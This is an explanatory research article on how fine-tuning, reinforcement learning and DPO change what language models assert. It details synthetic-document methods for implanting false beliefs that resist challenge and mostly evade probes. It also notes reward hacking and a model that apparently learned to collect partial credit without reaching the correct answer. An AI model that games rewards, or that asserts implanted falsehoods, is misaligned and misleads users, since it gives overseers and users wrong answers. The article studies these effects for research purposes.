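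Both SDF and prompting led the model to use the false claims in most of these contexts, although the egregious claims had less effect on practical tasks. Direct weight editing largely failed. It often implanted one part of a story without the rest, and making many more edits per claim didn't help.

One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to repair a trading program, it built the invented theory into its code and cited the invented researcher behind it. All the synthetic documents were in English, but the model asserted the false claims just as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

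High scores for events after the knowledge cutoff are weaker evidence that fine-tuning changed the model's answers. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the false versions, in which nothing happened, seemed plausible to the model even before fine-tuning. On direct questions about these events, the model also declined to answer about half the time before fine-tuning and a fifth of the time afterward, and the scores exclude those refusals.

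### Does the claim survive a challenge?

Prompting and SDF gave similar results until Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF models asserted their false claims only slightly less often, while the prompted models dropped theirs much more often. For example, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment, but the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

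The results were similar when a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. SDF models frequently argued back, using supporting details from the synthetic documents. When shown a text containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with it, the models usually failed to find the error, except with the least plausible claims.

The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. No method of extending the reasoning consistently weakened the claims, and the model switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it wrote that 350°F is common advice for baking cakes but still settled on 450°F.

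Evidence in the prompt had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the SDF models asserted the false claims far less often. But a simulated search that returned the false account also strongly affected the original model, which had never trained on the claim. For most types of claim, then, the SDF models changed their answers because they readily follow authoritative text in their context, not because they had hidden knowledge of the truth.

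### Does the model represent the claim as true?

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity as it processes a statement to predict whether the statement is true. They trained one on 200 true and false statements about ordinary people, companies and places. For most of the implanted claims, it classified the false version as true and the true version as false. But it did the same for prompted models, so this result is weak evidence of a lasting change.

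In a stricter test, however, probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained the probes to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, then tested them on the one left out. The probes missed all the false claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

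The probe results show that most of the implanted claims were not stored in quite the same way as ordinary knowledge, even when the model's answers gave no sign of it. But a probe can separate two groups of claims without the model treating one group as false. The probes were not merely detecting synthetic text, because the test included true implanted claims. However, the synthetic documents often presented the false claim as an unexpected discovery, so they contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes detected this.

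### How many documents does it take?

With 500 documents, the implanted claims had little effect. The models usually began to adopt them between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, the models asserted most of the subtle claims and the false events dated before the cutoff when asked directly. Adding more documents continued to strengthen the egregious claims.

Repeating documents could replace some of this text. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same but used fewer distinct documents, repeating each one more often. This did little harm for the more plausible claims. For one egregious claim, about a supposedly widespread programming practice, the share of answers consistent with it fell from 80% with 40,000 distinct documents to 50% with 2,000.

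Variety in the documents mattered more for indirect questions than for direct ones. In another comparison, the researchers held the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to apply the claim in other contexts. This fits the account of shared weights, because varied documents update the weights in many contexts rather than one.

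The apparent reliability of the documents made almost no difference. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, had no clear effect. Starting every document with a warning that it was synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false had a clear effect only for the egregious claims. When asked directly about such documents, the model easily recognized that they were false. But the SFT loss has no term for credibility. It falls whenever the model predicts the document better, and learning to assert the claim improves its predictions whether or not a warning precedes it.

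However, when the training examples were chats, each preceded by an instruction to pretend that the false account was true, the claim didn't carry over to ordinary conversations at all. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned to play a role without changing how it normally answers. Part of the reason may simply be that the instruction already made the false answer probable, so $1-p$ was small and there was little left to learn. But this can't be the whole explanation, because longer warnings that summarized the false account also made it easier to predict, and the model still learned the plausible claims.

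Chats without such an instruction could implant claims as effectively as documents if training covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's. The usual practice of training only on the assistant's messages was less effective. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models asserted the implanted claims at least as often as smaller ones.

These experiments are stronger evidence against the tally view for some claims than for others. One of the 24 claims concerned the last speaker of Jedek, a language of Peninsular Malaysia. Forty thousand documents may well be more than the pretraining corpus contained on that subject, so a tally would also predict success. The claim about cake temperature is a better test because the model's output identified the true figure as common advice.

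### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

SDF instilled some of the 24 claims more firmly than others, and what the model had already learned explains much of the difference. Before fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model gave to the false answers on multiple-choice questions. This predicted how well SDF would work, with $r^2$ values near 0.6 on most tests, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The original model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor.

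SDF gave the model only a weak belief in a false inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked what was wrong with a text that stated the law, the model correctly identified the law as false. When a test presented true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, neither SDF nor prompting was effective at getting the model to choose the false account for egregious claims.

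A likely reason for this is that basic knowledge is involved in so many contexts. The inverse square law bears on orbits, tides and satellites as well as on questions about the law itself. Documents about a fictional discovery update many of those contexts only weakly, so what the model learned in pretraining still largely determines its answers there. The outcome of a golfer's contract negotiations is relevant in far fewer contexts. A low starting probability on the direct question probably isn't enough to explain the difference. In the two-answer example, even one chance in a million took only eight updates to overcome, and 40,000 documents allow for thousands.

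### Later results with synthetic documents

Work in 2026 confirmed that a model can learn an implanted claim without using it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its researchers trained OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on about 9,600 long documents totalling 20.5 million tokens. The models often recalled the implanted information when asked about it, but it did not affect how they carried out a task.

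The Apollo researchers made the information more prominent by leaving out the tag and, in some experiments, the ordinary web text. Writing documents closer to the intended use also helped. For a programming task, a document linking European regulation to that kind of programming worked better than one about what regulators prefer in general. With the total amount of training fixed, training on the same documents three times often changed behaviour more than training once on three times as many.

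The training that produced these gains also lowered gpt-oss-120b's scores on general benchmarks, and between 2% and 10% of its answers started normally but then turned into random tokens or text that resembled a web document. The synthetic documents lacked chat formatting, and the researchers suspected that this made the model less likely to end its answers, but adding an end marker to the documents didn't solve the problem. In a comment below the post, a researcher from another team reports better results with Nemotron 3 120B, which was trained on the synthetic documents before chat fine-tuning instead of after it. That model acted on the implanted information and was as capable as a version trained without it.

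Other attempts to change behaviour through documents have had mixed results. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the attitude a model expressed when asked directly, but not its behaviour in related tasks. Models that learn to reward hack, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task, sometimes start to behave badly in other ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this side effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The training did not prevent it, even with ten times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. Both studies tested how far trained behaviour carries over to new contexts, which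 is a broader question than how often a model repeats a claim.

Fine-tuning can even make a model act as if it had learned a claim that appears in no training document. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, placing a tag containing the relevant claim before each document. They then put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on a claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 other claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Since the new claims had a training frequency of zero, the increase came entirely from what the model had learned to do with the tag.

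When a user asked whether the model was sure and then cited authoritative sources against the claim, the model retracted claims in the tag more often than claims implanted by ordinary SDF. But ordinary SDF did more damage to the model's general ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger measured how much more probability a model gave to the word "real" for real things than for fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. Training on 10,000 documents about a single false claim reduced that difference, even though scores on three standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

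## How does reinforcement learning raise or lower a claim's probability?

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers after they are scored. How often a claim appeared in the pretraining data affects how often the model makes that claim in its answers, but the score is not based on how many documents contain it.

### One training step

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, an automatic checker or a reward model scores each one, and the group's average score serves as the standard of comparison. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula for an answer's advantage over the rest of its group:

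$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in answers with a negative advantage. A larger advantage produces a larger change, up to a limit on the change from a single update.

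In the running example, answer A starts at 90% and answer B at 10%, matching their shares of the documents. Suppose B is correct, and a checker awards 1 point for B and none for A. The model writes eight answers, seven A and one B. The average score is 0.125, so B has an advantage of 2.65 and each A has an advantage of −0.38. If the update changes the two logits directly, with a step size of 1 and averaged over the group, B rises from 10% to 18%. A single supervised example of B would have raised it to 40%. But B appears more often in later groups, so training keeps reinforcing it.

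The documents affect which answers the model being trained produces, but not how the checker scores them. A reward model's own pretraining may influence its scores indirectly, because a reward model usually starts out as a language model. When B has a 10% probability, about 43% of groups of eight answers contain no B. Every answer in such a group scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group doesn't change the model's probabilities. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, discards these groups.

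If answer B starts with a probability of one in a million, a thousand groups of eight samples have less than a 1% chance of containing it even once. SFT doesn't have this problem, because its update is largest when the example's probability is lowest. In reinforcement learning, the average update before dividing by the standard deviation is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero for a very rare answer. The alternative loss that Li and colleagues tested has the same factor.

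### How reward combines with the starting probability

Many recipes subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which keeps the model close to a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, the objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

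where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, on which their training method DPO rests. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, so both terms fit into one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

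The expression $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, produces one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reference model and the reward. The objective is therefore highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$. This makes the optimal probability of an answer proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward.

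For two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi^*(A \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} \times e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$$

Reward adds $(r_B - r_A)/\beta$ to the reference model's log-odds. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

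The same formula holds for a whole claim if every answer that asserts it earns the same reward, because the same factor then multiplies the probability of each wording. If the rewards differ, the wordings with the highest rewards gain the most. The table gives an example of a rare claim competing with a common one.

| Starting probability of the rare claim | Reward advantage | β | Odds multiplied by | Optimal probability |
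|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.2 | 148 | 94% |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

A rare claim can overtake a common one if its reward advantage is large enough. If the common claim starts at 90% and the rare one at 10%, an advantage of 1 at β = 0.2 cuts the common claim to 6%. If the rare claim starts at one in a million, the same advantage leaves its probability negligible. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which a model should know about but shouldn't assert half the time. If the misconception and the truth start out equally likely, the same advantage for the truth would cut the misconception to 0.7%.

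As the last row of the table shows, β affects how low a claim's starting probability can be before the reward can't overcome it, and β is often set far below 0.2. One set of experiments, described below, used 0.001 and 0.01. At β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by about $10^{43}$, which would outweigh any realistic difference in pretraining frequency. DAPO and Olmo 3's recipe have no penalty. But the formula describes the ideal endpoint of training, and a real run can move towards it only by scoring answers that the model samples. When the penalty is this weak, the main obstacle for a rare claim is that the model may never produce it.

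### Rewarding formats with a known frequency

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tested how reward interacts with pretraining frequency. They trained small models from scratch on mixtures of math text that included sets of worked solutions. Each set had a recognizable format, so the researchers could tell which one a model was imitating. They then used reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

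In nearly every reinforcement learning run, the model soon wrote almost all its answers in one format. One model with 150 million parameters was first trained on a mixture containing one copy of the TinyGSM dataset, with 12.3 million solutions, and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, with about 7 million solutions in total. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, even though the mixture contained more TinyGSM solutions. Within one pass through the problems during reinforcement learning, it switched to the TinyGSM format.

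Zhao and colleagues then included eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four. The starting shares were similar, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but this time the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its accuracy fell. The extra copies therefore had an effect that couldn't be predicted from the starting shares, and reinforcement learning did not reliably find the better format. These are two contrasting runs on very small models, so they don't establish how often this happens.

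In another run, raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in a less favoured format, as expected from the formula. Model size also had an effect. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on three sets of solutions came to prefer explanations in ordinary language, even though these were its least common format at the start.

### Coverage

A behaviour has coverage if the starting model gives it enough probability for reinforcement learning to sample and reward it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage of good answers is necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed, and that next-token prediction tends to produce it. On this account, pretraining matters because it makes good answers probable enough to sample, even if other answers are more probable.

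Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by changing how likely models were to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates before reinforcement learning. To raise the probability, they fine-tuned models on film quotations, 20% of which were the target quotation. To lower it, they trained models away from the target. They then used reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which gave points only to answers that contained the exact quotation. The table shows how often each model produced it before and after reinforcement learning, in 10,000 samples.

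| Model | Raised start | Unmodified model | Suppressed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The reward was the same in every column, so the starting probability accounts for the differences within each row. Unmodified Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps, then quickly learned to produce the quotation almost every time. Unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached a final rate of 10.0%, about 20 times its starting rate, so it may have needed longer training, although Clay and colleagues describe it as a complete failure. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, never produced the quotation without help, so its size did not make up for a lack of coverage.

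The raised starting rates also show that a model's probabilities after fine-tuning can differ widely from the frequencies in its fine-tuning data. The quotation made up 20% of the examples for all four models, which then produced it between 8% and 43% of the time.

### Partial credit

A graded reward gives an almost correct answer more points than a bad one. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the target, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1 to get the score. An answer with a few of the right words now had a positive advantage over the rest of its group, so training could move the model towards the quotation before it had ever produced the quotation in full.

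With this reward, unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. Qwen3-8B and every model with a suppressed start stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues attribute the zeros to the lack of coverage. That explanation seems incomplete, because a graded reward can in principle distinguish bad answers from worse ones even if none is right.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives 67 pairs from one factor and 51 from the other. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A solver who counts (0, 0) twice gets 118.

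The sparse reward gave 1 point for the answer 117 and 0 for any other answer. For the graded reward, a larger language model checked each solution for five intermediate steps. Each step was worth between 0.05 and 0.25 points, with later steps worth more. An answer of 118 earned 0.6 points. The table shows the share of correct answers in 128 samples.

| Training | Raised start | Unmodified model | Suppressed start |
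|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Graded reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.0% |

Partial credit helped the unmodified model so much that it finished slightly ahead of the model with the raised starting rate. Some of its solutions combined steps differently from the solution used to raise the other model's rate. The model with the suppressed starting rate never gave the right answer, but its average graded reward rose to about 0.6. That matches both the reward for 118 and the sum of the five partial credits, so the model may have learned to earn all the credit available without reaching the correct answer.

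Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours that were almost absent from the starting model, but the behaviours in their successful runs were less rare than that. Before training, the unmodified model solved the AIME problem about once in 26 attempts, and Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation about once in 200. Every run that started with a success rate of zero stayed at zero. The AIME experiment used a single problem whose solution the researchers knew in advance, so the reward contained a great deal of information about the answer.

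Scores can change a model even when they contain no information. When Clay and colleagues gave Olmo 3 random scores on 100 math prompts, its accuracy on a set of grade-school problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions barely declined. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, became more accurate at math under similar training. Clay and colleagues argue that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so random rewards reinforce those answers most often, which helps only if they tend to be right. This explanation is incomplete, because likely answers also receive below-average random scores most often.

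### Does reinforcement learning only select?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, without adding new ones. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 256 attempts, that chance is 92% when $p$ = 1% and 2.5% when $p$ = 0.01%.

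Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on math, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

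Further checks support the idea of selection. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly all the ones that the trained model could. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to very hard problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this comparison covered only two problems.

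By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts. The update rules would suggest this result, since only RLVR requires the model to sample a solution before it can learn from it.

Whether a behaviour is "already in the base model" is a matter of degree, however, because softmax gives every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Their results apply to solutions that can be found within a few hundred or thousand attempts, and to training that rewards only final success. Clay and colleagues obtained a much larger gain by giving partial credit, which can make an uncommon behaviour dominant when sparse reward barely changes its probability. But 128 attempts would almost certainly have revealed the behaviour they trained, so their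 result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that repeated sampling can often match the gains from ordinary RLVR. Neither study shows whether reinforcement learning can create a behaviour from nothing.

### Gains, losses and statistical noise

Later work suggests that RLVR may not be pure selection. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, while others that had been solvable no longer were. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. A model that fails 256 times could still have a success rate of up to about 1% per attempt, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems.

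Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questions how strongly the original curves support the claim of a loss. The curves appeared to cross for all four model pairs that Yang took from Yue and colleagues, but only one pair passed a test for a real crossing. It passed narrowly, and failed after a correction for the number of tests. With samples of this size, such tests can easily miss small losses. The maximum answer length also distorts the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model reached the limit on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

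With a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, Yang found real crossings in two models with 1.5 billion parameters, meaning that training improved their results with few attempts but worsened them with many. One gained 7.6 percentage points on a single attempt and lost 2.0 points at 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. In a further experiment, four models trained with GRPO from the same small base model fell behind it at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A model trained with SFT stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

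The losses came from a small minority of problems. Before training, one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Between 2% and 3% of the problems the original models could solve collapsed in this way, with the trained model usually repeating a single wrong answer. The trained models still failed most of these problems even when Yang supplied the first few thousand tokens of a correct solution.

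According to Yang, training can sharpen a model's starting probabilities as well as reward its answers. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 11%, and sharpening squares every probability before rescaling them to add up to 1. If one wrong answer has the other 89%, the correct answer falls to 1.5%. If 89 different wrong answers have 1% each, it rises to 58%. The total probability of a wrong answer starts at 89% in both cases, but a single common mistake is a much bigger obstacle to the correct answer than many rare ones. Rewarding the correct answer raises its probability, but only if the model still samples it.

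*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between preserving rare correct answers, making common ones more reliable and discovering new ones. It argues that ordinary RLVR is suited to making common correct answers more reliable, while discovering new ones requires additions such as search, training on another model's solutions or rewards for intermediate steps.

### Rewarding factual answers

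Most of this research concerns math, where a model can work out an answer it has never seen. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on factual questions and told them to answer without reasoning first. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so training never directly rewarded the claims in the test.

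Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of questions from 30.2% to 46.4%. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same training questions, its accuracy was 29.5%. Two other models showed similar gains from reinforcement learning on the same test questions. The number of documents about the tested facts had not changed, and the training questions did not contain those facts, so neither can explain the improvement.

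The probability that a model gave the correct answer before training still predicted whether training would correct its mistake. Yang and colleagues took the questions that the original model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and sampled 128 answers to each from that model. Training corrected about 52% of the mistakes where the correct answer appeared 9 to 16 times in the sample, and about 84% where it appeared at least 65 times. It also corrected between 6% and 13% of the mistakes where the correct answer never appeared. Given 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the answers that the trained models gave readily, which fits the account of Yue and colleagues.

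Questions whose answers never appeared in the 128 samples were also the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training questions, but training on a sample of them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Over many rounds of training, the model occasionally found a right answer, and the reward reinforced it. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a much harder set on which the models initially scored around 4% to 5%.

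The gains also depended on rewarding a claim however it was worded. Llama-3.1-8B reached just 32.1% when only an exact match with the reference answer earned a reward. Exact matching counted correct answers with different wording as failures, which made rewards scarcer and training less effective.

### Which tokens change?

Researchers can also locate these changes within an answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared the next-token probabilities of models before and after RLVR at every position in answers written by the trained models. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the base model Qwen2.5-32B, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with a more conservative recipe.

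Where the probabilities did change, RLVR mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. SFT on the same base model changed probabilities at many more positions, throughout the answer. This difference makes sense because SFT trains a model to reproduce somebody else's text token by token, including stylistic choices that don't affect whether the answer is right. RLVR trains on the model's own text. Most tokens in that text already have a probability near 1, so the factor $1-p$ is near 0 and their probabilities stay almost unchanged.

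Changes at a small number of positions can still have a large effect. The team had the original model write answers but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, which recovered the gain in accuracy. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices erased the gain. A claim may depend on a single word such as "yes" or "no", so an average over positions is a poor measure of how much the claim's probability has changed.

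*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, from the same company, found that replacing about 10% of tokens was enough if the researchers chose those that training had made much less probable. Reinforcement learning also became substantially less effective when the team restricted the model's training samples to the most probable tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability. Rare tokens are therefore important during training, and coverage matters for individual tokens as well as for whole answers.

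Much of the change from reinforcement learning can occur at the start of a response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, compared Olmo-3-7B before and after reinforcement learning on math problems. Given the same preceding text, the two models' next-token probabilities differed most at the first two positions and little after that. Training raised the probability of one opening, a period and a blank line followed by "Okay", from 0.14 to 0.65. Supplying this opening to the base model, with no other change, raised its accuracy on a math benchmark from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning.

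An opening can change a claim's probability in the same way. Suppose a model asserts a claim 80% of the time after one opening and 30% of the time after any other. If training raises the probability of that opening from 14% to 65%, the claim's overall probability rises from 37% to about 63%, even though its probability after each opening stays the same.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect of "Okay" to the text used in midtraining, where the word began 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller midtraining set and retrained the model. When they made it begin its answers with "Chicken" after the period and blank line, it solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. "Okay" still worked when they supplied it, apparently because the model had learned the association earlier. But the probability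 of "Okay" after the period and blank line had dropped from 0.15 to about one in two million, so the model would almost never have sampled it during reinforcement learning.

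## Why can preference training lower the probability of the preferred answer?

DPO makes the preferred answer in each training pair more probable relative to the rejected one. It does not require the preferred answer to become more probable overall, and in practice that answer's probability often falls.

### What the DPO loss measures

Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from the KL-penalized optimum, which lets them write an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that somebody prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The prompt term then cancels, which leaves

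$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The expression in square brackets, called the margin, starts at zero because the model starts as a copy of the reference model. The loss falls whenever the margin grows.

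Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only three ways. Before training, the preferred answer has a probability of 30%, the rejected answer 30%, and a third answer, which isn't in the preference pair, 40%. After training, the probabilities are 20%, 2% and 78%. The preferred answer's log-ratio is ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.41 and the rejected answer's is ln(0.02/0.30) = −2.71, so the margin is 2.30. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, even though the preferred answer has lost a third of its probability and the model now usually gives the third answer.

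| | Before training | Preferred answer falls | Preferred answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 30% | 20% | 66% |
| Rejected answer | 30% | 2% | 7% |
| Unlabelled answer | 40% | 78% | 28% |
| Loss (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

The last column shows the result if training adjusts the three logits directly. Each update then raises the preferred answer's logit, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged, so the preferred answer always gains probability. Both outcomes make the preferred answer 10 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If one model minimizes the DPO loss, so does any other model with the same ratios among the answers in the data, however it divides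 the remaining probability.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss can also be derived from a different objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the data. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as any answer in the data, then at the optimum of that objective every answer in the data, including the preferred ones, has at most 37% of its reference probability. This result describes an ideal endpoint, not the path of a real training run, but it means that the preferred answer's probability can fall even when the loss is perfectly minimized.

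The updates also shrink slowly. The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$, which starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.25 when the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of 59,000. Training can therefore keep lowering a rejected answer's probability long after the model has practically stopped producing it.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement for training runs in which the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers both fall. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

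To test whether displacement occurs only with long answers or large datasets, they trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained most |
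|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

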